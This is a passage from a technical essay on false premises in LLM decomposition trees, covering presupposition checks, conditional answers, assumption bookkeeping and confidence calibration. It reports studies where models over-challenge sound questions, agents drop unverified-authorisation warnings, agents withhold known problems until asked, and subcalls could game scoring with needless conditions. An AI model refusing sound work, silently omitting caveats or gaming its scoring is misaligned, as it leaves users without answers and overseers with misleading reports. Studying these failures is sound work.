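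### Rewriting the subquestion

The parent in the bridge example could replace its why-question with three shorter ones: "Did the 2021 inspection find corrosion on either bridge? If so, on which one? What caused it?" A subcall with a pointer to the inspection report would answer "the South Bridge" to the second, and the question about causes would not contain the false premise. Without the report, a subcall could only guess or say that it doesn't know. Even a guess would do less harm than an explanation of the North Bridge's corrosion, because guesses from several subcalls would probably differ and the parent could notice the disagreement.

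Rewriting takes longer because the parent can't send the question about the cause until the bridge is identified, whereas it could have sent the original question at the same time as the ones about traffic and cost.

Roy Dipta and Ferraro built this kind of rewriting into a system that checks claims against supplied evidence. One prompt splits a claim into questions. A second gives the model examples of loaded questions with their replacements, and has it rewrite each new question the same way. "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?" becomes a question about whether there was an Oscar that year, then whether any Bollywood film won it, then which one. A final call takes the claim, the evidence and all the questions, and outputs whether the evidence supports the claim.

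They tested the system on biomedical claims from the BioNLI dataset and Wikipedia claims from the WiCE dataset, using two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and OpenAI's o4-mini. Their main result is a gain of 2 to 5% over a model that judges the claim without any questions. That gain combines the effects of splitting the claim and removing presuppositions. The table separates the two effects for one of the Qwen models, QwQ-32B, using three versions of the final prompt. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported ones.

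| Claims and final prompt | No questions | Ordinary questions | Rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioNLI, MiniCheck prompt | 77.58 | 78.04 | 78.32 |
| BioNLI, structured prompt 1 | 72.34 | 76.72 | 77.73 |
| BioNLI, structured prompt 2 | 73.74 | 76.57 | 76.57 |
| WiCE, MiniCheck prompt | 80.70 | 81.72 | 82.25 |
| WiCE, structured prompt 1 | 73.41 | 78.23 | 76.42 |
| WiCE, structured prompt 2 | 76.36 | 79.32 | 79.03 |

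Ordinary questions raised the score by 2.7 points on average. Rewriting them made almost no difference on average, though the effect ranged from a loss of 1.8 points in one row to a gain of 1.0 point in others.

Results were better for o4-mini on a sample of 300 BioNLI claims, where rewriting added 1.3 to 3.5 points over ordinary questions. All of that gain came from unsupported claims. With one prompt, accuracy on those claims rose from 57.0% to 64.7%, while accuracy on supported claims fell from 85.7% to 85.0%. The rewritten questions seem to have made the model more sceptical, which helped because it had been accepting too many claims. On WiCE, where it had less of that problem, the change ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 0.7.

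In these tests the final call had all the evidence, so it could check a premise itself even if the questions assumed it. An isolated subcall can't, so rewriting might help more in a decomposition tree. But Roy Dipta and Ferraro also tried a version closer to a tree, in which the model first answered the questions and the final call received its answers. Adding the answers lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 3.2 points in five of six comparisons. Roy Dipta and Ferraro suspect that mistakes in the answers carried over into the verdict.

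They did not check by hand whether the rewritten questions were free of presuppositions, and one of their own examples still contains them. The model turned three questions about a drug's effect on a kidney hormone into twelve, but the twelve include all three originals word for word. One of them is "What is the cause of the reduction in furosemide-stimulated renin release?", which assumes there was a reduction. Another item in the list reads "If yes, what is reflected in them?" A subcall that received only that sentence could not work out what "them" means, though a model with the whole list might.

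Rewriting also doesn't help when the parent has misread the request, as GPT-5 did when it mistook the title of a novel for a song. Stojanovska and colleagues suggest that targeted training might stop orchestrators from adding unsupported details, provided it worked across subjects and pairings of orchestrator and executor.

### Verifying each presupposition

The check can also happen in the subcall. Kim and colleagues, who studied unanswerable search queries, proposed three steps: generate the question's presuppositions, verify each one against a document, and explain any that fail. They generated presuppositions with grammatical rules, and 83% of the results were valid. The rest were ungrammatical or not presupposed by the question. For instance, a rule for possessives turned "Bachelor's degree" into the claim that a bachelor has a degree.

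In a small study, five raters preferred a reply that named the failed presupposition to one that only called the question unanswerable. Such a reply would also be more useful to a parent node, because a statement like "I could not verify that the inspection found corrosion on the North Bridge" identifies the claim to look up.

Kim and colleagues counted a presupposition as failed whenever the document neither stated nor implied it. Documents omit many true things, so a checker that follows this rule will reject many sound questions, and a subcall with no documents would have to reject every question.

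Wang and Blanco (2025), in *Identifying and Answering Questions with False Assumptions*, had GPT-4o list the assumptions instead, including ones that grammar doesn't reveal. For "When did the San Andreas Fault last erupt?" it listed that the fault is a geological feature, that it can erupt, and that it has erupted at a known time. The system then checks each assumption against up to ten sentences retrieved from Wikipedia and rejects the question if any assumption fails.

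Checking a list of assumptions did not clearly improve detection. When GPT-4o was given the same retrieved evidence and asked only whether the question had a false assumption, it was right 83.9% of the time on a set of invented questions and 76.5% on a set of search queries. Checking the list scored 86.0% and 73.9%. The list does identify which assumption failed, but checking it takes an average of 4.7 extra model calls per question, which would be about 183 extra calls for the tree with 39 subquestions.

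Long lists of assumptions also make wrong rejections more likely. If a sound question has five assumptions and the checker has an independent 3% chance of wrongly rejecting each one, it will reject the question about 14% of the time.

Wang and Blanco argue that a question can rest on a mistake without stating anything false, so verifying facts is not enough. Their example is "Why can bald people grow beards?" Bald people can grow beards, but whoever asks seems to assume that beards and head hair are the same kind of hair. Such a mistake matters when helping a confused user, but it is less of a problem for a subcall, because the question has a true answer that the parent can safely use.

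A false premise may also interfere with the checking itself. *Verification Trap* (2026) reports experiments in which models wrote 64 candidate programs for each task and a selection step picked one. Adding a false premise to the task hardly changed how often at least one of the 64 was correct. But cases where the selection step passed over a correct program rose by 5 to 14 percentage points, and by 6 points even for the largest model (32 billion parameters). A checker that sees the whole loaded question might be misled in a similar way, so it may be safer to give it only the statement to verify.

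### Sound questions that fail the check

Most work on false premises measures how many of them a system catches. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, also measured how methods for catching them handle questions with true premises. They tested four small models and Gemini 3 Flash on four sets of questions. In nearly all settings, methods that rejected more false premises also rejected more true ones.

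The trade-off was severe on patient questions about cancer. For *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models write questions around common myths and kept the ones whose false premises a model had failed to correct. (They also tried a system in which agents play doctors discussing a case. It corrected 2.2% of the false premises, compared with 5.8% for GPT-4o alone, so adding agents is no substitute for a check.) The next table gives the share of Gemini 3 Flash's answers, produced without outside evidence, that received the top score of 5.

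| Method | False premises fully corrected | Sound questions answered normally |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 29% | 100% |
| Use a prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 50% | 96% |
| List the presuppositions and check each | 57% | 63% |
| First ask whether the question has a false premise | 92% | 5% |
| Use a prompt tuned only on false-premise questions | 97% | 21% |

The prompt in the last row came from an automatic method that repeatedly revises a prompt to raise its score. When the method was given only questions with false premises, it produced a prompt that makes the model dispute nearly everything. A developer who tested a premise check only on flawed questions would choose one of the bottom two rows.

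Gemini 3 Flash did much better on ordinary questions from Reddit, fully correcting 70% of false premises when it answered directly. When it had web search and first commented on the question's presuppositions, it corrected 73%, but the share of questions with sound premises that it answered normally fell from 100% to 95%. So the trade-off can be mild for a capable model on familiar subjects, but the check also improved correction very little.

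Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the fact-checking step by giving models correct lists of presuppositions to judge. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 96% of the false presuppositions about cancer but accepted only 31% of the true ones. On simpler statements about people and places, it rejected 94% and accepted 76%. Reasoning first did not fix this, and it lowered acceptance of the true simpler statements from 66% to 51% when the model had every available passage. The researchers conclude that the checkers reject whatever they cannot prove, which would be a serious weakness in a subcall that sees only one sentence.

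About 13% of 100 labelled questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, had false premises. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 21%. When the scores were weighted by that 13%, direct answering did best overall. By the published scores, though, the prompt tuned on both kinds of question tied with direct answering for Gemini 3 Flash on the cancer questions, at about 4.65 out of 5.

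That weighted score treats a missed false premise as no worse than a wrong challenge to a true one. A user may agree, but in a decomposition tree one mistake can do much more harm than the other.

### Challenging only the suspicious questions

A less drastic approach is to check only the questions that seem likely to have a false premise. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, with 120 false-premise questions and 120 sound ones from the same Reddit collection. When told only to answer, the model disputed none of the false premises. When a challenge prompt told it to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it disputed 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions. In one case, it claimed that the antibiotic ointment Neosporin is not an antibiotic.

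This blanket check has a false-challenge rate of 57%. The instruction made the model more likely to object, but not much better at identifying which questions deserved an objection. Lin and colleagues' warning about database questions had a similar side effect.

Wagner then used a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input after the model has processed the question. Given one false-premise question and one sound one, the probe ranked the false-premise question as more suspicious 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 65% for asking the model directly whether the premise holds. The system sent only the most suspicious 35% of questions to the challenge prompt and answered the rest normally.

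| Policy | False premises disputed | Sound questions disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge every question | 74% | 57% |
| Challenge a random 35% | 26% | 20% |
| Challenge the 35% the probe flags | 42% | 14% |

With the probe, results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model were similar, at 41% and 16%. Without the probe, the challenge prompt was useless because the model disputed 76% of false premises and 78% of sound ones.

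These are small tests on small models, and a stronger model might need less help to tell the two kinds of question apart. A probe also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide. A model can also dispute a false premise without correcting it. Only 53% of the Llama model's explicit objections matched the known correction, though the automatic comparison probably missed some valid ones.

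### When a check is worth its cost

Whether a check is worth using depends on how much a missed false premise costs compared with a wrong challenge. Let p be the share of questions with false premises, h the share of those that the check catches, and f its false-challenge rate. The check prevents p × h misses per question and causes (1 − p) × f wrong challenges. It pays if a miss costs more than

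(1 − p) × f / (p × h)

times as much as a wrong challenge.

When 13 of every 100 questions have false premises, the probe-gated check catches 5.5 of them and wrongly challenges 12.2 sound questions. It is therefore worth using if a miss does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a wrong challenge. The blanket check catches 9.6 and wrongly challenges 49.6, so a miss would have to do more than about 5.2 times as much harm.

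Those figures compare each check with no check. Switching from the gated check to the blanket one would add 4.2 catches and 37.4 wrong challenges, which is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 9 times as bad as a wrong challenge. The thresholds change quickly with the share of false premises, as this table shows for the same two checks.

| Questions with false premises | Gated check instead of none | Blanket check instead of none | Blanket check instead of gated |
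|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5.2 | 12.1 | 21.1 |
| 13% | 2.2 | 5.2 | 9.0 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The calculation assumes that every catch prevents the loss. If only the objections with a matching correction (53%) prevent it, the gated check's threshold at 13% rises from 2.2 to about 4.2.

Nobody has measured how often machine-written subquestions contain false presuppositions, and the rate surely varies within a tree. In the experiment by Stojanovska and colleagues, nearly all of the media that GPT-5 added to new book titles were wrong. Not every wrong medium creates a false presupposition, but with so many errors, even a crude check is worth having. A designer could use the stricter check only where the parent has added a detail from memory about something recent, and leave other subquestions alone.

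### Wrong challenges in a tree

Even a false-challenge rate of 14% leads to many wrong challenges in a large tree. If a tree has 21 sound subquestions and each has an independent 14% chance of being wrongly challenged, the chance that all of them pass is only 4%. With 39 sound subquestions, there would be five or six wrong challenges on average, so parent nodes will routinely have to handle them.

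A wrong challenge does the most damage when the parent believes it, because it is then just another false answer. Take the tree with 39 subquestions, where parents pass on 90% of corrupted answers. Suppose 3% of subquestions have false premises and unchecked subcalls accept them all, so that the root answer is wrong 59% of the time. If the gated check catches 42% of the false premises and parents handle every challenge correctly, the failure rate falls to 40%. If parents believe every wrong challenge, it rises to 98%. To come out ahead, they have to see through more than 90% of the wrong challenges. (If 13% of subquestions had false premises, about 55% would be enough.)

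The orchestrators in the delegation experiment questioned only about 3% of the answers they received, so a parent may not do this unprompted. It should treat a challenge as a reason to recheck the evidence, not as a finding. In the bridge example, the parent has the inspection report and can settle the matter by opening it.

When a wrong challenge wastes only one such lookup, checking becomes much more worthwhile, because a missed false premise can ruin the whole tree. As a rough estimate, suppose a lookup takes as much compute as one subcall, and a wrong root answer is as bad as having to rerun all 39 subcalls. If parents pass on 90% of corrupted answers, a miss just below the root does as much harm on average as about 35 wasted lookups, and a miss at the bottom level as much as about 28. Both figures are far above the gated check's threshold of 2.2, and above the 9 that would justify the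 blanket check.

If parents pass on only 30%, a miss wastes about 12 lookups at the first level, 3.5 at the second and 1 at the third. The gated check is then worth using at the first two levels but not at the bottom, where most of the subquestions are. A wrong answer that leads to repair money being spent on the wrong bridge would do far more harm than 39 wasted subcalls, which could justify checking the bottom level too.

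## Answering under stated assumptions

A subcall without access to the inspection report can't verify that the North Bridge has corroded. If it disputes every premise it can't verify, it will dispute most sound questions too. It could instead answer, "If the 2021 inspection found corrosion on the North Bridge, the likely cause is road salt." This conditional answer has the form "if P, then A", and the subcall can give it without determining whether P is true. The answer also avoids repeating the parent's mistake, because it can be true when P is false, whereas a direct answer entails whatever the question presupposes.

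The parent then has to decide whether P is true, and it often has better evidence than the subcall. In the bridge example, the parent has the report.

### What the parent can do with the "if"

The parent can confirm P and use A as an ordinary answer, reject P and discard A, or pass P up as a condition on its own answer.

To confirm P, the parent has to open the inspection report and find the line about the North Bridge. The line reads "South Bridge", so the parent rejects P, drops the explanation about salt, asks about the South Bridge, and recommends repairing that one first. If the report had named the North Bridge, checking the condition would have taken one lookup, and the parent could have used the answer straight away. But the parent already treated P as true when it wrote the subquestion, so it may well confirm P from memory without opening the report.

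A parent that can't determine whether P is true can return "If the 2021 inspection found corrosion on the North Bridge, repair that bridge first." Anyone higher up who has the inspection report, or remembers the inspection, can then find the mistake. A bare recommendation to repair the North Bridge would leave out the assumption they need to check.

Stating an assumption in a subanswer doesn't help if the parent drops it when using that answer. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) gives a constructed example. A user asks for final approval only if the supplier's eligibility has been verified. A planning agent notes that eligibility is "assumed" and that verification is unavailable, and a purchasing agent then approves the supplier based on that note.

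Assumptions that fit together still need to be confirmed. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) points out, about conditional proofs, that showing a set of assumptions could all be true doesn't show that they are true of the actual system. A county could have rust on its North Bridge, so the subcall's assumption will pass any consistency check that doesn't include the report.

### De Kleer's bookkeeping

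Withdrawing A when P fails is hard because the parent may have used A in several conclusions, and the calls above it may have used A in several more. AI researchers developed programs called truth maintenance systems for this problem decades ago. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes the version that best fits conditional answers.

De Kleer had worked on a program that finds faults in electronic circuits. It assumes that every component works, predicts what the circuit will do, and compares the predictions with measurements. When a prediction is wrong, at least one of the components assumed to work in making it must be broken, so the program has to record which assumptions each prediction used.

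Earlier truth maintenance systems held one consistent set of beliefs at a time and marked every statement as believed or not. De Kleer's system gives each statement a label, which lists the sets of assumptions that are enough to derive it. A set that leads to a contradiction is called a nogood. The system keeps every label

- sound, meaning that the statement follows from each set listed;
- consistent, meaning that no listed set is contradictory;
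- complete, meaning that any other consistent set that yields the statement contains a listed one;
- minimal, meaning that no listed set contains another.

To label a new conclusion, the system takes one set from the label of each statement the conclusion follows from and merges them. It does this for every possible combination, then deletes any merged set that contains a nogood or another merged set.

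In de Kleer's example, the system infers y = 0 from x + y = 1 and x = 1. The equation x + y = 1 holds under the assumptions {A, B} or {B, C, D}, and x = 1 holds under {A, C} or {D, E}. The set {A, B, E} is a nogood, meaning that its assumptions are inconsistent together. Combining each set for the first equation with each set for the second gives {A, B, C}, {A, B, D, E}, {A, B, C, D} and {B, C, D, E}. The system deletes {A, B, D, E} because it contains the nogood, and {A, B, C, D} because {A, B, C} is already enough. So y = 0 holds under {A, B, C} or {B, C, D, E}.

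The system does all of this without interpreting the statements, which it treats only as symbols. It has no way to assess whether an assumption is plausible, and another program must supply the assumptions and inferences.

### The bridges with labels

Suppose the county's question splits into one about how fast the North Bridge is getting worse and one about lorries on the South Bridge. The North Bridge question splits again, into the cause of its corrosion and how much salt the county will spread there. The subcalls state three assumptions:

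- N: the 2021 inspection found corrosion on the North Bridge.
- S: the 2021 inspection found corrosion on the South Bridge.
- W: the county will go on salting its roads as it does now.

This table shows some of the conclusions as information arrives. The first piece of information is that the inspection found corrosion on only one bridge, which makes {N, S} a nogood. The parent then opens the report, which rules out N.

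| Conclusion | At first | Only one bridge has rust | N is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2: Salt is rusting the North Bridge | {N} | {N} | none |
| Level 1: The North Bridge will get worse every winter | {N, W} | {N, W} | none |
| Level 1: Lorries should avoid the South Bridge | {S} | {S} | {S} |
| Root: Repair the North Bridge first | {N, W} | {N, W} | none |
| Root: Repair the South Bridge first | {S} | {S} | {S} |
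| Root: Ask for money to treat both | {N, S} | none | none |
| Root: Hire a firm that treats rusted steel | {N}, {S} | {N}, {S} | {S} |

The rival recommendations can coexist until the parent reads the report, because neither needs both N and S. When N fails, the system withdraws everything that depended on it, including the recommendation two levels above the bad answer. It keeps the advice about hiring a firm, which also had support from the South Bridge. If the parent had discarded everything it had concluded since the bad answer, it would have lost that advice.

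The same method can withdraw an answer that is wrong for some other reason. De Kleer recommends giving each step that might need retracting its own extra assumption, and contradicting that assumption if the step turns out to be bad. In a tree, the extra assumption could be "the subcall answered correctly".

Labels can get very large when conclusions have alternative supports. In a tree with 39 subquestions, 27 of them at the bottom, the root's label would hold 2^27 sets, or about 134 million, if the root needed all the bottom answers and each could rest on either of two assumptions. If each answer has only one set of assumptions, the root's label is a single set at any depth, though that set can be large.

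### How many assumptions reach the root

If each of the 39 subquestions adds one independent assumption with a 97% chance of being true, the chance that all of them hold is 0.97^39, or about 30%. To raise that to 90%, each assumption would need about a 99.7% chance of being true.

A list of assumptions joined by "and" treats each one as if the root answer needed it, though some won't matter. This is the earlier model of a deep tree with a transmission probability of 1. If the lorry traffic settles which bridge comes first, the parent can drop its conditions about salt, but it first has to establish that they are irrelevant.

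Parents can also shorten the list by confirming or rejecting conditions as they arrive. If each parent settles a share s of the conditions it receives, then on average b(1 − s) conditions per parent remain from the level below, and (b(1 − s))^k conditions from level k remain on the final answer. The next table uses three branches and counts the root as a parent.

| Depth | Assumptions made | Chance that all hold | Left if parents settle half | Left if parents settle 80% |
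|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 91% | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 12 | 69% | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 39 | 30% | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 120 | 3% | 12.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 363 | under 0.01% | 19.8 | 1.4 |

When each parent has three branches, the list of assumptions stays short in a deep tree only if parents settle more than two thirds of the assumptions they receive. Calls near the root probably settle a smaller share than calls lower down, because they are further from the evidence.

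The count of 39 is also too high when subquestions share a premise. If every question in a branch assumes only what the question at the top of the branch assumed, the whole tree has three distinct assumptions, and the chance that all of them hold is back to 91%. De Kleer's labels count a shared assumption once, provided the program recognises it as the same assumption when two subcalls word it differently.

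### Ought's experiment with film reviews

Ought tested a form of conditional reasoning with people in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (January 2020). It wanted to find out whether judges who each saw one step of an argument could together tell whether its conclusion was true.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or just as sure that it was false. They then built a case for the claim from subclaims, each supported by short quotes from the review. Another expert added quotes meant to undermine each step.

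Some judges saw the root claim and the subclaims and rated how likely the root claim was, "assuming all of the subclaims are true". Other judges assessed whether the subclaims were true, each rating a single subclaim against its quotes. At least four people rated each step, and Ought counted the root claim as true only if every step in the tree passed.

The analysis covers 49 trees, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. At depth 2, they had 207 steps. Ought chose how to combine the ratings for a step, and the minimum combined rating required, after seeing the data. It looked for the settings with the highest recall (the share of true claims accepted) that kept precision (the share of accepted claims that were true) above 80%.

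| Depth | What the tree contained | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Claim only | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | Claim and quotes | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | Claim, subclaims and quotes | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

At depth 2, the judges accepted 10 true claims and one false one, and rejected 14 other true claims. The precision of 0.91 therefore depends on a single mistake. It also depends on the settings, which effectively let the most sceptical judge decide each step. When Ought took the median rating and required at least 75%, precision fell to 0.60 and recall to 0.25. The results don't show whether depth 2 was better than depth 1.

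To study the errors, Ought used a setting between these, with 9 false positives and 12 false negatives. In 8 of the 9 false positives, judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing. One root claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The root claim followed from the subclaims only if the excitement was about the politics, and nobody had written that assumption down. The opposing expert couldn't point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotes from the review.

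Most of the false negatives came from flawed claims or trees, or from evidence too spread out to fit into a few short quotes. The weakest-link rule would also make false negatives more common in larger trees. If each sound step had an independent 10% chance of failing, a true claim with 4 steps would pass 66% of the time and one with 40 steps only 1.5% of the time.

Ought listed other limitations. Its own employees wrote the claims and the trees, and knew what the experiment was for. Some judges at depth 2 saw more text than those at depth 1, and the instructions changed slightly during the experiment. The sample is small, and ratings of the same step varied widely. Still, the film example shows a weakness of conditional answers. A judge can accept "if these subclaims are true, so is the claim" when that conditional is false, because the missing assumption isn't stated.

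### Assumptions that nobody states

A subcall can only state the assumptions it identifies. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models to write programs that predict outcomes from past records, and found that models often don't mention the assumptions they need.

One task was to predict how likely a child is to be referred to a welfare hotline again if nobody investigates. Some families in the records had been investigated and helped, which may have changed their outcomes, so one version of the prompt told the models to use only uninvestigated cases. This works only under certain assumptions, including that those cases don't differ from the investigated ones in ways the records leave out. The prompt didn't ask the models to name these assumptions. Across this and two similar tasks, six models tested in August 2026 named a necessary assumption in 2.4%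 of the responses that followed the instruction, and five newer models did so in 21.1%. Claude Opus 5.5 named one in 29 of its 30 responses on child welfare.

Asking agents helps in at least some cases. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes using agents to verify an operating system. The developers found it infeasible to review everything a coordinator and its many sub-agents were assuming, and a bad assumption could stall the work for no visible reason. Sometimes the agents "knew" of a serious problem but mentioned it only when someone asked.

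*Solver Agent* (2026), a system for calculations in theoretical physics, must record how it interprets a problem before deriving anything, with each assumption as a separate entry. Later steps cite the entries they rely on, and a checker looks for unrecorded assumptions. The system's developers acknowledge that it can still make a choice without identifying it as one.

The bridge question is easier than these cases because its wording contains the false premise. The subcall can turn "Why did the 2021 inspection find corrosion on the North Bridge?" into the statement that the inspection found corrosion there, and attach it to the answer as an assumption without detecting that it is false. This avoids the difficulty behind the Moses illusion, in which people answer a question without noticing that it contains the wrong name.

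Answering under stated assumptions wouldn't have helped with *The Night We Met*, because the subquestion about the song had no false premise. The parent would have had to record its own assumption that the user meant the song and attach it to the subquestion's answer.

### When the "if" is false

Another objection is that a conditional answer is useless when P is false, even if the reasoning from P to A is perfect. The county needs to know about the South Bridge, and a good explanation of rust on the North Bridge doesn't help it decide which bridge to repair.

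Wasted subcalls usually do less harm than a wrong recommendation, and a parent can limit them by checking P before the branch grows. In the tree with 39 subquestions, a false premise at the first level can waste 13 subcalls, which one lookup could prevent. A false premise at the bottom level wastes only one, so it makes sense to let the subcall answer first and check P only if the answer would affect the result.

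The parent may also be able to reuse the answer's general explanation as a lead. Salt could be rusting the South Bridge too, though checking this would require a new subcall.

A subcall could evade the question by attaching so many conditions that its answer is almost certainly correct as a conditional but useless. Developers will reward this if they train or score subcalls only on whether A follows from P. To prevent it, they would also have to penalise conditions that the answer doesn't need.

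### When the "if" gets lost

If every subcall lists everything its question presupposes, the one claim worth checking will be mixed in with claims nobody doubts, such as that a North Bridge exists, and the parent may start to ignore the list.

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026), which treats assumptions as a security matter, recommends attaching the critical ones to the claims they support rather than trying to capture every background belief. But a subcall can misjudge which assumptions are critical. In the bridge example, it could reasonably rank the inspection's finding as more critical than the bridge's existence, because the finding is more specific and less likely to be common knowledge. *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (2026) describes a stricter system, which turns statistical theory into computer-checked proofs.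 One of its agents removes any assumption it can't trace to the source text, and consults the user only when there is evidence that the proof needs the assumption.

Agents may drop even a short "if" when they pass an answer along. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) reports how often agents preserved a warning that nobody had verified an authorisation. Agents that summarised the message dropped the warning in 10% to 13% of outputs. Models that compressed the message into a memory note dropped the warning in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Some summaries kept the warning but separated it from the claim, for example by calling a request authorised and then adding "Verification not available."

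A condition from the bottom of a three-level tree has to pass through three parents. If each parent loses 12% of conditions, about 68% reach the root's answer. If each loses 36%, about 26% do. These figures assume that losses are independent and that a parent treats an "if" much as those agents treated a warning.

Conditions may get lost mainly because they are repeatedly rewritten. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested chains of eight agents in which each left a short note for the next. A full chain got only about as far as a single agent had after four lives. Most of the loss arose because each agent wrote its note from the previous note, and an agent that could read the full record recovered most of it. In a decomposition tree, this favours storing conditions in a shared ledger and passing up references to them, so that no parent has to restate them.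 The ledger can stay much smaller than the subcalls' full working.

### Whether later steps use the record

A model can state a limitation and then ignore it. When Zhang and Coston gave no guidance, the five newer models often explained that past decisions had affected the outcomes in the records, then wrote code that didn't account for this. This happened in 57% of responses about child welfare, 40% about healthcare and 14% about employment. Many of these responses warned that the code didn't estimate outcomes without intervention, but a parent that used only the numbers would have missed the warning.

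A plain description of how decisions affect outcomes nearly eliminated the problem for the newer models, which then wrote correct code in 1,345 of 1,350 responses. Evidently the models could already apply the method but lacked information about the setting. By contrast, telling executors to report blocked pages had mixed results in the delegation experiment by Stojanovska and colleagues.

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of record-keeping. In its system, a language model adds each remark in a conversation to a map that records what every claim depends on and whether it still holds. An ordinary program then follows the links. In one scenario, a team chooses some software on three assumptions, including an unconfirmed one about long documents. When that assumption fails, the program has to flag the software decision but not an unrelated decision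 about access.

The program was given 64 cases with the correct links already filled in and had to identify which conclusions would fail if a given premise did. It found all of them in 13 cases when it checked only conclusions that rested directly on the premise, and in all 64 when it followed the links to the end. Following the links matters in a decomposition tree because the root answer is usually several steps away from the premise. GPT-4o also got all 64 cases right when it read only the relevant chain, and 61 when it had to read the whole file, so even an older model can trace the consequences once the links are written down.

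He and colleagues also tested whether the map improved later answers. One test used a long list of facts, many of which were replaced by later entries, and some questions required linking several current facts. On those questions, five models scored 4% to 13% with ordinary retrieval and 64% to 74% with the map. On long open-ended conversations, the map helped much less, and only where someone had revised a premise. The average score rose from 0.202 to 0.249 in those cases and fell slightly, from 0.353 to 0.347, where no premise had been revised.

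These results are encouraging, but in all of these tests the text signals that a premise has changed. In the county's tree, nothing does until somebody opens the inspection report. The map can then be used to withdraw the right conclusions, but it doesn't prompt anyone to open the report.

When a premise fails, removing A from the parent's context seems safer than telling the parent to disregard it. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) reports that a model can acknowledge a correction and still give an answer shaped by the interpretation it was supposed to drop. The map avoids some of this by showing the answering model only the entries that still stand.

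Some systems enforce conditions instead of relying on a model to respect them. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), agents write programs to play the video game Seaquest, and declare what each rule assumes and how to check it. The game engine runs the checks at every step and skips any rule whose assumption has failed. The personal assistant in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) keeps a ledger of what it and the user have agreed, marking each entry as confirmed, pending or rejected. Before the assistant does anything with outside effects, a model finds the relevant entry, and fixed rules block the action if the entry is still pending. After two blocked attempts in a row, the system takes the tool away and the assistant has to reply to the user.

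A tree could apply the same rule to its final answer. If the claim "the 2021 inspection found corrosion on the North Bridge" were marked as pending, the root couldn't recommend a repair that depended on that claim until a call had opened the inspection report.

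## Attaching confidence to answers

A subcall can return a number with its answer, such as 0.95 for "road salt". Numbers fit easily into the short messages of a decomposition tree, and a parent can compare and combine them. But the parent needs to know what the 0.95 measures. It could be the probability that the answer is right if the premise is true (the conditional confidence), or the probability that the parent can safely use the answer, which also depends on whether the premise is true.

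### Two probabilities in one number

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the 2021 inspection found corrosion on the North Bridge, and the subcall is 95% sure that, if it did, salt is the cause. The parent can use the answer only if the premise is true and the answer is right. The chance of that is 0.6 × 0.95, or 0.57.

If a parent uses 0.95 as the probability that an answer is usable, it will predict 5 bad answers in every 100 like this one, but 43 will be bad. If it rechecks only answers with confidence below 0.9, it won't recheck any of these.

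The parent can use 0.57 alone to decide whether to rely on the answer, but not to decide what to check. A premise probability of 0.95 and a conditional confidence of 0.6 also multiply to 0.57, but in that case the parent should look for better evidence about the cause, whereas in the bridge example it should open the inspection report.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar split for agents that operate a computer from screenshots. They would estimate whether the agent has found the right button separately from whether its action is right given that button. An agent can mistake one button for another and then reason well from the mistake, which leaves it "confidently wrong about a premise it never questioned". A test that records only whether the task succeeded can't distinguish this kind of mistake from a wrong action on the right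 button.

The screenshot agent can look at the screen again, but a subcall without the inspection report cannot check its premise. Its best estimate of the premise probability is the share of similar subquestions that have true premises. If that share is 94%, it could report 0.94 for every subquestion. This would be right on average, but the North Bridge question would get the same number as the subquestions with true premises. The parent has the report, so it could record a premise probability when it writes the subquestion. But if it has misread the report, it will probably record a number close to 1.

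Past results might give a better estimate. In the delegation experiment, the media that GPT-5 added to book titles were usually right for older books and usually wrong for new ones. A program given only the book's age and whether the parent had added a medium could have assigned very different premise probabilities to the two groups.

### Calibration

A confidence estimate is calibrated if, among all the answers given confidence p, a fraction p are right. With Y = 1 for a right answer and c for the stated confidence, the condition is

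Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p

A subcall that reports 0.94 every time is well calibrated if 94% of its answers are right, but its reports don't help anyone find the other 6%. Researchers therefore usually measure both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, so zero is perfect. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

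Calibration also depends on which questions developers use to test it. If every test question has a true premise, the test measures only conditional confidence. A subcall that reports 0.95 confidence could be perfectly calibrated on this test and still give usable answers only 57% of the time in a tree where 40% of the premises are false.

### Why calibrated steps can give a wrong product

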